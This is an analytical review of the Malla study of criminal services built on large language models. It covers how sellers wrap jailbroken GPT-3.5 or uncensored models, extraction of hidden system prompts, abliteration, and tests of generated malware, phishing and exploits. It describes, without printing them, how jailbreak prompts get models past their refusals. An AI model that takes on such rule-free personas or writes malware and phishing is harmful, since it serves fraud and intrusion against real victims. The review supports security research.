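# The Malla study of criminal services built on large language models (Lin et al., USENIX Security 2024)

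## What the study counted and how the data were collected

Zilong Lin, Jian Cui, Xiaojing Liao and XiaoFeng Wang, computer scientists at Indiana University Bloomington, coined the word "Malla", from "malicious LLM applications", for software that uses a large language model to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. A large language model (LLM) is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text or code in reply to a request. The researchers collected 212 Mallas in 2023 and presented their results at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major academic conference on computer security, in Philadelphia in August 2024 (Lin et al., 2024). They wanted to know who runs Mallas, how the operators build them and earn money from them, and how the operators get a model to do work that its maker forbids.

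In July 2023, *WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023) described a chatbot for writing business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Kelley, a former criminal hacker, wrote the post with the email security company SlashNext, and it ends by inviting readers to try SlashNext's own product. Later that month, the security firm Netenrich reported that a second tool, FraudGPT, was on the messaging app Telegram and dark web markets. Widespread press coverage followed, although Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found that many users of criminal forums doubted such models were useful. Both the sellers of these tools and the companies selling protection against them had reason to exaggerate what the tools could do. Lin and colleagues tried to obtain the tools and measure them.

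### How a Malla works

Most Mallas put their own name and interface on someone else's LLM, called the backend model. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually runs this model and sells access to it. These companies train their models to refuse requests for malware or fraud. A Malla's operator can get past the refusals with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The operator can also use an uncensored model, which answers harmful requests without a jailbreak because nobody trained it to refuse or because somebody removed that training.

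Lin and colleagues describe a workflow of six steps from provider to buyer. One of their 14 commercial examples, XXXGPT, went through it like this:

1. The provider took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and put a jailbreak prompt in front of it.
2. The provider put a demonstration copy on Poe, a hosting platform. (Hosting platforms are legitimate websites where users publish chatbots built on other companies' models. Other providers ran their own web servers.)
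3. An advertisement went up on XSS.is, an underground forum.
4. A buyer who saw the advertisement went to a storefront website and paid in cryptocurrency.
5. The buyer typed requests into the application.
6. The backend model wrote the malicious code, and the application passed it on.

The provider never needs special access or much skill in machine learning. The authors assume the provider has the abilities of an ordinary user.

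Lin et al. divide Mallas into two types. A Malla *service* is advertised for sale on an underground market or forum. A Malla *project* is open to anyone on a public hosting platform, so it involves no advertising or purchase (steps 3 and 4). The study found 14 services and 198 projects, using two quite different searches.

### The search for services

To find the services, Lin and colleagues compiled 145 keywords related to language models, with the help of a tool that advertisers use to find search terms. They searched for these keywords on five marketplaces reachable only through the anonymity network Tor (Abacus, Kerberos, Kingdom, WeTheNorth and MGM Grand) and on four forums (Hack Forums, XSS.is, BreachForums and BlackHatWorld). They used programs to copy the pages and solved the sites' CAPTCHAs by hand. They collected 13,353 listings, covering November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released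 ChatGPT, to October 12, 2023.

GPT-4 filtered the listings first, and the researchers then checked the text and images of those that remained. This left 25 listings for 14 services, fewer than one in 500 of the listings collected. The 25 came from five of the nine sites, and one seller had posted 11 of them. The researchers give no error rate for the GPT-4 step, so it is hard to know how many genuine advertisements it removed.

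Lin et al. also took their test questions from the listings, where sellers often post screenshots of their product answering a criminal request. The team copied 45 of these requests, which the study calls malicious prompts: 35 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The prompts come from the trade itself, but sellers presumably advertise with requests that their product handled well, so the prompts probably make the services look somewhat better than they are.

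Next the researchers tried to obtain all 14 services. They first asked each seller for a free trial copy and paid only if the seller would not give one. They obtained nine services, two as free copies and seven by purchase. The five they could not obtain include names that had made the news. According to the websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, buyers would automatically receive access by email after paying in cryptocurrency, but the researchers paid and received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became alarmed when they asked what the product could do, and refused the sale. The researchers do not explain why they could not obtain the fifth, DarkBARD.

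The study did not test WormGPT or FraudGPT. Its only WormGPT output is code from the seller's advertising, which the researchers used for one comparison. Some sellers suspected the researchers of being "white hats", security people posing as customers. That could explain a refusal like DarkBERT's, but it is a poor explanation for the other three cases, where delivery was supposed to be automatic. Fraud is a better explanation, particularly since other buyers complained on forums that they had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and users had called FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams. The study's count of fourteen therefore covers advertised services, of which the researchers could show that nine existed as working software. The problem seems to have grown since then. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes an increase in fraudulent offers that list capabilities without demonstrating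 them. Even so, the old brand names have lasted, and the security firm Rapid7 still treated FraudGPT as a family of tools in 2026.

### The search for projects

The other 198 Mallas came from Poe, which Quora owns, and FlowGPT, a similar platform. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract 73 topic keywords from the service listings and searched both platforms for them. They used a text classifier to filter the results by title, description, welcome message and visible prompt, then tested the remaining ones with the malicious prompts.

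| Stage | Poe | FlowGPT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by keyword | 575 | 174 | 749 |
| Flagged by the text classifier | 417 | 154 | 571 |
| Counted as Malla projects after testing | 125 | 73 | 198 |

The classifier is an odd choice because it detects "not safe for work" text rather than criminal intent. It let through three quarters of its input, and nearly all the real sorting happened in the last stage.

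The researchers used a generous rule for counting a project as a Malla. They ran each prompt three times on a project, and one valid answer out of the three was enough. They defined a valid answer as one with malicious content in a usable form, but the failures they list concern only form: code that does not compile, emails that a broad audience would struggle to read, and web pages that a browser cannot run. A project also needed only one of three abilities. Of the 198 projects, 184 could write malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails and 31 could make phishing pages.

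How low is that bar? The authors kept 26,730 replies from the projects, which is exactly 198 projects times 45 prompts times three tries, so every project had 135 chances. Suppose that success on any one prompt was enough, as the wording suggests, and that a chatbot gives a valid malicious answer just once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, its chance of passing is

$$1 - 0.99^{135} \approx 0.74.$$

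In other words, a chatbot that fails 99 times out of 100 would probably still count.

This would be a smaller worry if the study had a baseline. Of the 198 projects, 174 ran on GPT-3.5. If plain GPT-3.5 would have given valid answers to the same 45 prompts fairly often, then some of these projects are ordinary chatbots with menacing names. Lin and colleagues score four uncensored models by themselves, but they report no such score for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, the models behind all but two of the projects.

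The label "Malla project" is probably fair for most of the 198 projects. The researchers recovered a jailbreak prompt for 197 of them, so almost every owner had at least tried to switch off the model's refusals. When asked for malicious code, the average project also gave code that compiled in 26 percent of replies on Poe and 30 percent on FlowGPT, well above the rule's minimum. The rule cannot show how much the jailbreak added, or whether the owner or any visitor meant to commit a crime.

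With some work, readers could fill part of this gap from the published data. To train a tool for identifying backend models, Lin et al. sent all 45 prompts to plain GPT-3.5 many times. They published the replies but do not report how many were valid.

### What the number 212 means

Of the 212 Mallas, 198 (93 percent) were pages that anybody could open on two public websites, Poe and FlowGPT, and 14 were products for sale. Press accounts have often missed this distinction. Slashdot's *The Underground World of Black-Market AI Chatbots is Thriving* (2024) quotes a Fast Company article that places more than 200 malicious models on underground marketplaces. Red Sky Alliance's *Demand for Malicious LLMs*, a repost of a trade news story, places all 212 there and misdates the data collection to 2024 instead of 2023. Cyware's summary of that story, *Underground Demand for Malicious LLMs is Robust*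 (2024), describes all 212 as "for sale". *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the correct split between Poe, FlowGPT and the rest, but still calls them all services and says their providers sell them in hackers' marketplaces. Iyer's careful account, *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models, Researchers Find OpenAI Models Power* (2024), also describes two free projects on FlowGPT as services.

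The paper's abstract mentions 212 Mallas and "their proliferation in underground marketplaces" in the same sentence, so someone who reads only the abstract is likely to assume, mistakenly, that all 212 were offered in those marketplaces.

The underground part of the count has grown slightly since publication. The list in the study's code repository, *malicious-gpt*, has 220 entries, 22 from the underground and the same 198 from the two platforms.

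### Ethics and the released data

The study involved paying criminals and generating malware to test their services. The university's institutional review board, which vets research for possible harm, approved both the purchases and the testing. With the board's advice, the researchers wrote rules for dealing with sellers, such as always asking for a free copy first and never trying to find out who a seller was. They also followed US Justice Department guidance on sting operations and cited earlier cybercrime studies that had bought illicit goods. They believe the benefit to society far outweighs a small added risk. That is plausible for purchases of this size, although they don't report how much they spent in total, and at least three of the payments went to sellers who delivered nothing.

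The researchers used a single registered account on Poe and FlowGPT, kept to the daily query limits and deleted their chats after each session. They reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Poe and FlowGPT. In November 2023, Poe asked for the names of the projects. FlowGPT had not replied by the time they submitted the paper.

Lin et al. released the 45 malicious prompts, the Mallas' replies to them (including working malicious code), and 182 jailbreak prompts. They defend the release on the grounds that the makers of safety filters need real examples. A company can add the prompts to the system that screens its users' requests, or train its model to refuse them. The release could also give new sellers ready-made material for a malicious service, and the study's own results support this concern. When the researchers combined publicly available jailbreak prompts with the malicious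 prompts, GPT-3.5 wrote code very similar to what some of the paid services produced, and in one case identical except for the comments.

Of the 182 jailbreak prompts in the release, 127 were already public on the projects' own pages. The owners of other projects had hidden theirs, but the researchers extracted 52 of those with a trick that makes a chatbot repeat its instructions, so releasing them added new material to what was public. The danger has presumably faded, since most of the prompts targeted GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Still, Lin and colleagues go too far in the official guide to the released files when they state, "This artifact does not raise any ethical concerns." In the same guide, they warn that the files may set off virus detectors and ask users not to misuse them.

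The release is a good scientific resource. Its guide sets out three results that others can reproduce: the quality scores for the Mallas' output, the identification of the backend models of three services, and the success rate of the method for extracting hidden prompts, which worked on 133 of the 143 projects whose prompts the researchers could already see. Some of the outside tools cost money or have rate limits, so the release also includes stored intermediate results. The repository's expected output differs slightly from the published table. For example, the share of Evil-GPT's code that compiles is 54 percent in one and 57 percent in the other.

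The study's selection of services is harder to check than its measurements. The repository has both keyword lists and the final list of Mallas, but the four datasets named in the guide do not include the 13,353 market listings, so an outsider cannot repeat the step that cut those listings to 25.

Lin and colleagues warn that they had to rely on the services, models and prompts they could observe, that this may bias the results, and that they "exercise caution when drawing conclusions". They don't say which direction the bias is likely to run. The count of 14 services is probably too low, because the search covered nine sites and no Telegram channels, although Netenrich had found FraudGPT circulating on Telegram. The keywords used to find the projects came from the services' advertisements, so the search favored projects described in similar terms. Any similarity between the two groups is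 therefore partly a product of the method.

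## Which models ran the services and how safeguards were avoided

Lin and colleagues identified a Malla's backend model in three ways. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so the researchers could read which model each program called. BadGPT, EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT ran on websites, so the researchers recorded the traffic between their own computer and the seller's server. For XXXGPT and all 198 projects, they read the hosting page, because Poe and FlowGPT show which model each chatbot uses.

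Traffic is the weakest of these. If the seller's server passes a request on to OpenAI, that second step leaves no trace on the buyer's computer. Traffic was enough to identify BadGPT's model, but for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT it gave at most clues, and the researchers built a classifier to settle those three cases. Altogether they name eight models:

| Backend model | Company or group | Projects | Services |
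|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 174 | BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT |
| Claude-instant | Anthropic | 14 | none |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 6 | none |
| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI | 2 | none |
| Claude-2-100k | Anthropic | 2 | none |
| Davinci-003 | OpenAI | 0 | Evil-GPT, DarkGPT |
| Davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0 | WolfGPT |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Tap | 0 | FreedomGPT |

CodeGPT and MakerGPT, two of the nine services that the researchers obtained, are missing here because the paper names no model for either, though it lists both as relying on jailbreak prompts. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the services that used GPT-3.5, with two in one of its tables and three named in the text.

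GPT-3.5 ran 88 percent of the projects. Lin and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no limit on queries, unlike the other models, and because more jailbreak prompts were in circulation for it. They also say that it "appears to be particularly susceptible" to jailbreaks, but the counts cannot show this. They don't report how many of the ordinary chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT ran on GPT-3.5. If most of them did, the 174 projects that used it may just reflect how common the model was on those platforms.

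### How the classifier worked

The classifier relies on the fact that different models have different habits of writing, much as human authors do. The researchers built it like this:

1. They chose six candidate models: GPT-3.5, Davinci-002, Davinci-003, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, Pygmalion-13B and GPT-J, an older open model.
2. They sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code, at 21 settings of "temperature" (which controls how random a model's answers are), six times each. That makes 6 × 20 × 21 × 6 = 15,120 queries. Six failed, which left 15,114 answers.
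3. They separated the prose in each answer from the code. A tool called SBERT turned the prose into a vector, meaning a list of numbers that represents its content, and a tool called Code2Vec did the same for the code. They then joined the two vectors.
4. They trained a convolutional neural network to predict, from the joined vector, which candidate had written the answer.
5. They ran the trained network on answers from the three services.

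The researchers trained the network on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. Precision and recall were both 0.87. When the network attributed an answer to a model, it was right about 87 percent of the time, and it correctly identified about 87 percent of the answers each model had written.

That figure probably overstates the network's performance a little. Each candidate answered each request 126 times, and at low temperatures many of those answers must have been nearly identical. The researchers don't mention keeping all the answers to one request in the same fifth of the data. If they didn't, the network was partly tested on near copies of its training data. The candidates also received the requests alone, whereas a service may add a jailbreak prompt that changes how its model writes.

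The network attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. It had only six possible outputs, with no option for "none of these". The outputs did not include GPT-4 or the two Claude models, although the study found 22 projects that used them. If DarkGPT had run on GPT-4, the network would still have attributed it to one of the six.

So the verdicts need support from elsewhere, and they have some:

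- DarkGPT's own chat page claimed that it ran on Davinci-003.
- EscapeGPT's traffic contained one field naming GPT-3.5 and another naming a jailbreak.
- FreedomGPT said that it used a model called Liberty, and the download link for Liberty led to Luna. When the researchers tested Luna by itself, its quality scores were also close to FreedomGPT's.

Random guessing among six models would match all three clues only once in 216 tries. This is decent evidence that the network did better than chance, though the FreedomGPT match is weaker evidence than it looks. No other Malla in the study used Luna, so Luna was presumably a candidate only because FreedomGPT linked to it. Luna was also the only Llama 2 model on the list, so a different model derived from Llama 2 might well have received the same label. The EscapeGPT result is the most secure because its clue came from the working software rather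 than a sales pitch.

### Jailbroken models and uncensored ones

Nearly all the projects, including XXXGPT and EscapeGPT, relied on jailbreaking a commercial model. A jailbreak prompt typically instructs the model to play a character with no rules.

The other method is to build the service on an uncensored model. Pygmalion-13B is a version of Meta's Llama-13B that its makers trained further on sexual and other "not safe for work" material so that it would stay in character during role-play. Luna is a similar modification of Llama 2. Anyone can download either model. The code for WolfGPT and Evil-GPT was simpler and sent the buyer's request to Davinci-002 or Davinci-003 without adding a prompt.

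Lin and colleagues count the two Davinci models as uncensored because they answered such requests without a jailbreak. That fits the definition, but it groups them with models such as Luna, which a seller can run on their own machine and nobody else can switch off. The Davinci models were OpenAI's commercial products, and customers could reach them only through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI could therefore switch them off for everyone, and when it retired them in January 2024, the three services that depended on them stopped working.

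The paper's labels make the use of uncensored models look more common than it was. Its first table marks five services as using an uncensored model, but later sections identify one of them, EscapeGPT, as jailbroken GPT-3.5. Three of the other four used OpenAI's Davinci. FreedomGPT is the only service shown to depend on a model that its provider could download and keep. Six of the seven services with a known backend, and 196 of the 198 projects, ran on models controlled by OpenAI or Anthropic.

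### The 182 jailbreak prompts and the free alternative

The study includes 182 jailbreak prompts, three of which belonged to services. Another 127 came from the 143 projects that displayed their prompts, some of which shared a prompt. The researchers recovered the other 52 from 54 of the 55 projects that hid theirs.

The recovered prompts are approximations. When the researchers tested the same method on projects whose prompts they could already read, the recovered text scored 0.88 for similarity of wording and 0.83 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The study also uses "jailbreak prompt" loosely. Pygmalion-13B needs no jailbreak, but the count must include at least one of the two projects that used it, because the researchers lacked a prompt for only one project.

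It seems fairly clear that EscapeGPT's provider took its prompt from the internet. The researchers recovered part of the prompt and found a public jailbreak prompt that gives the model much the same character to play. For the other services, they compared the ten most typical words in the Malla prompts with those in 744 public jailbreak prompts, and concluded that the two groups are similar in meaning. This evidence is weak, because only three of the ten public words ("chatgpt", "openai" and "unethical") appear in any of the Malla lists, and those three would be expected in almost any attempt to jailbreak ChatGPT.

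An appendix to the paper compares the output instead. The researchers tested public jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 and kept the 96 that still worked. They combined these with the malicious prompts, ran each combination three times, and got 3,908 answers containing code. They then compared this code with 146 answers from the services, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements that two pieces of code share by the number that appear in either one:

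$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The highest similarity was 0.84, for both MakerGPT and XXXGPT. Anyone with access to GPT-3.5 and a free prompt could therefore get at least some of what these services sold.

The comparison doesn't show much more than that. Average similarity to the public-jailbreak output was only 0.05 to 0.28. The Malla study used similarity to *other services'* code as its benchmark, where the highest score was just 0.51. But the public set contains about 27 times as many answers as the service set, and the best match in a larger set is usually closer.

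The averages don't have this problem. For the five services that the researchers queried, output was on average more similar to the public output than to that of the other services, by 0.03 to 0.07. The researchers write that this holds "consistently", although the WormGPT code they took from advertisements was slightly less similar to the public output (0.16) than to the other services' output (0.17). A more serious difficulty is that the pattern also holds for Evil-GPT, which ran on Davinci-003 and used no jailbreak prompt. Similar output evidently doesn't require a copied prompt, since models that receive the same request for a common type of program often write similar programs.

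### Uncensored models since 2023

The Malla study found few downloadable models in criminal use, but the supply of uncensored models has grown greatly since. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a follow-up led by the same first author, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and mapped which models and training datasets each one derived from. Using this map, a neural network labeled 11,598 of them uncensored. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

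One reason for the growth is that removing a model's refusals now takes little effort. Developers used to have to train the model further, either on harmful examples or on data with the refusals removed. A newer method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it without further training. In a small sample, models answered 13 percent of harmful requests before abliteration and 68 percent afterwards.

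The 11,598 models include 8,647 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, which leaves fewer than 3,000 others. The difference between uncensored and censored models is one of degree. In tests, 84 models labelled uncensored answered 69 percent of harmful requests, while 22 censored models answered 23 percent. For requests about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent.

The "uncensored" label also covers some ordinary models. The most downloaded model with that label is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with about 20 million downloads. It is a base model from the French company Mistral, and developers around the world use it as a starting point for their own products. It has no safeguards because nobody had added any yet. It meets the study's definition of "uncensored", but its download count is almost no evidence of criminal use. The same is true of GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models, which are also in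 the top ten.

The uses that developers advertise are mostly sexual. They mention erotic or similar role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity in those of 413. Lin, Li and colleagues also searched 16,106 posts from three underground forums for the models' names and found 32 listings that involved them. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for products like WormGPT. The listings mention 61 models, about half a percent of the total. The true number is surely higher, because a search by name would miss sellers who conceal their model, but these listings are the follow-up's direct evidence of forum use.

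The follow-up also conflicts with the first study on which model powers EscapeGPT. It says the model is reportedly GPT-J, citing the seller's forum advertisement. The first study's answer, GPT-3.5, is better supported. GPT-J was among that study's six candidates, but both the classifier and the traffic pointed to GPT-3.5.

### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

In December 2026, Russian media reported on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University. According to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), underground sellers were offering general-purpose models as specialized hacking AI with the restrictions removed. The analysts examined leaked source code from one such service and found an open Mistral model that drew its answers from public cybersecurity articles and was instructed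 to pose as an AI without limits. The advertisement promised automatic scanning for open network ports, as well as viruses that change their own code to escape detection, but neither function existed.

CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) has the keyword "Mistral-7B", so the model was probably a close relative of the one at the top of the 2025 list, if not the same one. Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) cites experts who say that buyers are overpaying for ordinary, *safe* models, while another study describes a seemingly similar model as uncensored. Both descriptions can be fair, because a small model may refuse very little and still be of little use to a criminal if it can't do what the seller promised.

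This is a single leaked service, so it doesn't show that every product on the market is equally empty. Better models are available to sellers who want them, though the seller in the leak apparently saw no need for one. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* that the same study estimates open models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after five to 13 months.

### What the proposed remedies could reach

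Lin and colleagues propose several remedies that the companies running the models could apply. Filtering and training based on the released prompts work against jailbreaks, and in 2023 they could have affected almost all the projects and the three services on GPT-3.5. They do little about a downloaded model, because the person running it decides whether to install a filter and can undo the training with abliteration.

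Lin et al. also want companies to offer strongly censored models by default and give only vetted users access to uncensored ones. That would have worked for Davinci, which OpenAI controlled, but it is too late to restrict access to Luna and Pygmalion-13B because their files are already public.

For downloadable models, the 2025 follow-up recommends that the services where people train models vet the training data, and that Hugging Face search for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for user reports. Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models as not suitable for every audience. More searching would probably make these models harder for a beginner to find. But abliteration leaves no training data to vet, and 3,826 of the models had already spread to other sites. Hugging Face would also need a narrower definition of "uncensored" than the study's, or it would remove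 Mistral-7B-v0.1.

The remaining proposals don't depend on the type of model. Poe and FlowGPT could enforce rules against malicious chatbots whichever model they use, and FlowGPT could set clear terms for Pygmalion-13B, which it offered without explicit guidelines. Sellix.io and BTCPay Server, whose shop and payment systems several sellers used, could do more to shut out such sellers. That could stop sales by either route, including sales of a relabelled Mistral, which a better filter at OpenAI wouldn't affect.

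## How well the generated malware and phishing worked

Lin and colleagues' largest test of the Mallas' output was automated. They sent 31 of the 45 malicious prompts to the nine services they had obtained and to all 198 projects, three times each. Of these prompts, 21 asked for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They left out the other 14 code prompts, which named other programming languages or none, because they could reliably check only Python, C and C++ at scale.

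Each reply then went through three filters:

1. **Format compliance.** The reply has to contain the kind of thing the prompt requested. A pattern-matching script looks for a block of code or, in the case of an email, for an opening such as "Dear" or "Subject:".
2. **Compilability, validity or readability.** Code has to compile. A website has to pass a syntax check and display in a browser. An email has to score 12 or lower on the Gunning fog index, a measure of how hard a text is to read.
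3. **Evasion.** A detection tool has to miss whatever is left. For code and websites the tool was VirusTotal, which runs a file past dozens of antivirus products. For emails it was OOPSpam, a spam filter.

The fog index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. "Complex" words are, roughly, those of three or more syllables:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \cdot \frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

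The scores at all three stages are percentages of all the replies the Malla gave to that type of prompt. DarkGPT, for example, gave 21 × 3 = 63 replies to the code prompts. All 63 contained code, so its format compliance was 100 percent. Of these, 41 compiled (65 percent). VirusTotal flagged one of the 41, a piece of ransomware, which left 40 and an evasion rate of 40/63, or 63 percent. The remaining 37 percent consists of the flagged program and 22 that didn't compile, so it isn't the share of DarkGPT's malware that antivirus products caught.

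| Malla | Code (%): format / compiles / evades | Emails (%): format / readable / evades | Websites (%): format / valid / evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | 78 / 67 / 67 | 100 / 50 / 25 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| DarkGPT | 100 / 65 / 63 | 100 / 87 / 13 | 80 / 33 / 33 |
| WolfGPT | 89 / 52 / 52 | 100 / 100 / 67 | 67 / 13 / 13 |
| BadGPT | 35 / 22 / 19 | 80 / 13 / 0 | 20 / 13 / 13 |
| XXXGPT | 14 / 5 / 5 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 27 / 27 |
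| Average project, Poe | 37 / 26 / 25 | 44 / 21 / 5 | 32 / 21 / 21 |
| Average project, FlowGPT | 45 / 30 / 29 | 37 / 21 / 4 | 25 / 20 / 20 |

The email and website scores are each based on only 15 replies (five prompts, tried three times each), so a single email changes a service's score by almost seven points.

The scores that make EscapeGPT look like the best service for code and websites probably come from far fewer replies than the other services' scores. A full set has 15 emails, so its readability score of 50 percent would mean 7.5 readable emails, which is impossible. Nine services answering all 45 prompts three times would have given 1,215 replies, but the paper lists 1,107. The instructions in *malicious-gpt* mention 25 files of replies, but three runs of nine services would make 27. These figures fit if eight services gave the full 135 replies each and EscapeGPT gave 27, in one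 incomplete run. Its email scores would then describe four emails, one of which passed the spam filter, and its perfect website score would describe at most five pages. The researchers don't mention a shortfall. The other eight services' scores all fit the full number of replies, so DarkGPT's are the safer example of what a good service could do in 2023.

### Refusals mattered more than price

BadGPT's code score is about a third of DarkGPT's, mainly because BadGPT produced code in only 22 of 63 replies. Of those 22 programs, 14 compiled (64 percent), close to DarkGPT's rate of 65 percent.

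The other services split the same way. The three built on OpenAI's Davinci models, which needed no jailbreak, gave code in 89 to 100 percent of replies. BadGPT, CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 or used jailbreak prompts, gave it in 14 to 52 percent. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the replies without code were refusals. For the phishing website prompts, they do report that 55 percent of replies from the projects on Poe and 48 percent from those on FlowGPT were refusals on ethical grounds. It seems that GPT-3.5's safeguards still worked much of the time, even in products advertised as having none.

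The researchers found no clear correlation between price and quality, though nine services are too few to reveal a weak one. BadGPT cost $120 a month. XXXGPT cost $90 a month and produced three programs that compiled in 63 tries, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and produced 36. The average free project on Poe beat four of the nine services at producing code that compiled.

### Short emails and the spam filter

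OOPSpam stopped most of the emails that reached it. The published rates imply that the eight services other than EscapeGPT wrote 61 readable emails, of which OOPSpam stopped 43. Ten of WolfGPT's 15 emails got through, compared with eight of the 46 from the other seven services combined.

Lin and colleagues attribute WolfGPT's advantage to the length of its emails. OOPSpam gives weight to words that are common in spam. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, including 3.1 spam words, while those of the other services averaged 196 words, including 8.2 spam words. That is about 4.6 spam words per hundred for WolfGPT and 4.2 for the others, so WolfGPT's writing was, if anything, slightly spammier. Users of the other services could presumably have gotten much of the same advantage by asking for shorter emails.

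### What it means that VirusTotal missed the code

The same eight services generated about 165 programs that compiled and 20 working phishing sites. VirusTotal flagged only around ten of the programs and one of the sites.

This is weak evidence of danger, although it supports in a narrow sense the researchers' claim that Mallas can "circumvent today's detection". Antivirus products recognize much of the malware they catch by its signature, a kind of fingerprint taken from code that somebody has already reported. A program that a model has just written has no signature on file, and the researchers confirmed that nobody had previously reported any of their generated programs to VirusTotal. A new, harmless program would usually pass too. The study did not compare the generated malware with new malware written by people, so it does not show that LLMs write unusually stealthy malware.

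Code that compiles also may not work. For Python, the check covers little more than syntax, so a program can pass it and still crash on its first line. Evasion rates apply only to the time of the test. In the guide to their released files, Lin and colleagues warn that rerunning the tests may give different scores because the outside tools may behave differently.

Two security professionals spent four days checking whether 30 programs and 30 websites that had passed every filter were malicious. Half came from services and half from projects. Seven of the 60 were harmless: four programs for tasks such as processing text, and three websites that were either empty personal pages or just sent visitors on to the real site. The other programs included ones for deleting files, stealing browser cookies and giving an attacker remote control of a computer. So most of the evading output was at least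 aimed at doing harm. Since 26 of the 30 programs were malicious, the true share of malicious programs among those that passed every filter could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent, assuming the sample was random, which the paper doesn't specify.

### Attacks on real flaws

Writing exploits, programs that break into a system through a particular flaw in its software, is a harder test. Some sellers had advertised that their product could do this, and their screenshots showed three publicly catalogued flaws from 2022. Two were in VICIdial, an open-source system for call centers, and allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input field. The third was a buffer overflow in a Siemens device, which an attacker triggers by sending more data than the program has room for.

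The researchers installed the vulnerable version of VICIdial and asked all nine services for exploits. They got 50 programs for its two flaws, and 22 of them compiled. None of those changed the database or revealed any data.

Most of the programs didn't try to exploit the flaw. Only five contained SQL injection code. Eight printed a description of the flaw, eight downloaded the web page describing it, and two targeted another kind of flaw. (These add up to 23, one more than the total, so the researchers must have counted one program twice or made an error.) The prompts probably explain a lot of this, because they identified the flaw only by a link to its catalogue entry. At least six of the nine services ran on OpenAI models whose training data ended in 2021, before these entries existed. If the service couldn't open the link, the model had to guess what the flaw was. The test is a fair check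 of the sellers' advertising, but it probably understates what the same models could have done with a proper description.

Lin and colleagues had no Siemens device, so they tested the attack code on an easier target, a deliberately insecure practice site called WebGoat. They used all 39 programs that compiled, including 17 written for the Siemens flaw. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. Those were two of the weakest services in the automatic code test, which is another reason not to judge a service's usefulness to an attacker by whether its code compiles. The successful programs used textbook techniques that work on a site with textbook flaws. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed* calls it encouraging that the services didn't get far, which was a reasonable reaction to models of that generation.

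### Could people spot the phishing?

For the last test, the researchers recruited US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each. After dropping 17 people who had rushed or left questions blank, they had 83 participants. Each saw nine emails and nine websites. For each type, the researchers drew items at random from a pool of 30 made by Mallas, 30 other phishing items and 30 genuine ones. The other phishing items predated GPT-3.5, so that no LLM could have written them, and the genuine emails came from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "sort of" when asked whether each item was phishing.

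| Item shown | Emails called phishing | Websites called phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a Malla | 192 of 246 (78%) | 194 of 266 (73%) |
| Other phishing | 174 of 251 (69%) | 139 of 240 (58%) |
| Genuine | 93 of 250 (37%) | 108 of 241 (45%) |

(The paper prints 39.20 percent for genuine emails. That would be 98 of 250, so either the count or the percentage is a misprint.)

Participants caught the Malla-made items more often than the other phishing, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the Malla-made phishing was of lower quality. The website result is fairly solid. The email gap is less certain. It would be a little over two standard errors if every answer were independent, but participants each gave several answers, all about the same small pool of emails.

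A bigger problem is that participants mistook more than a third of genuine emails and nearly half of genuine websites for phishing. The survey had told them to look for phishing, and almost all of them already knew what it was. A busy person reading their inbox is much less suspicious, so the 78 percent doesn't show how many people would avoid these emails in real life.

Participants also saw no sender addresses or web addresses, because the Mallas hadn't produced any and the researchers removed them from the other items to keep the comparison fair. These addresses are often the best clues to phishing. The researchers acknowledge that leaving them out could make the phishing look more effective than it would be in practice.

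The study also does not separate the quality of the writing from the type of scam. Of the 30 Malla emails, 23 urgently demanded account details, money or something similar, and participants often said this urgency was how they recognized an email as phishing. Only nine of the 30 other phishing emails did this, while most of the rest invited the reader to open an attachment or get in touch. The Malla emails were all responses to the same five prompts, and the models wrote pushy emails about accounts at least partly because the prompts called for them.

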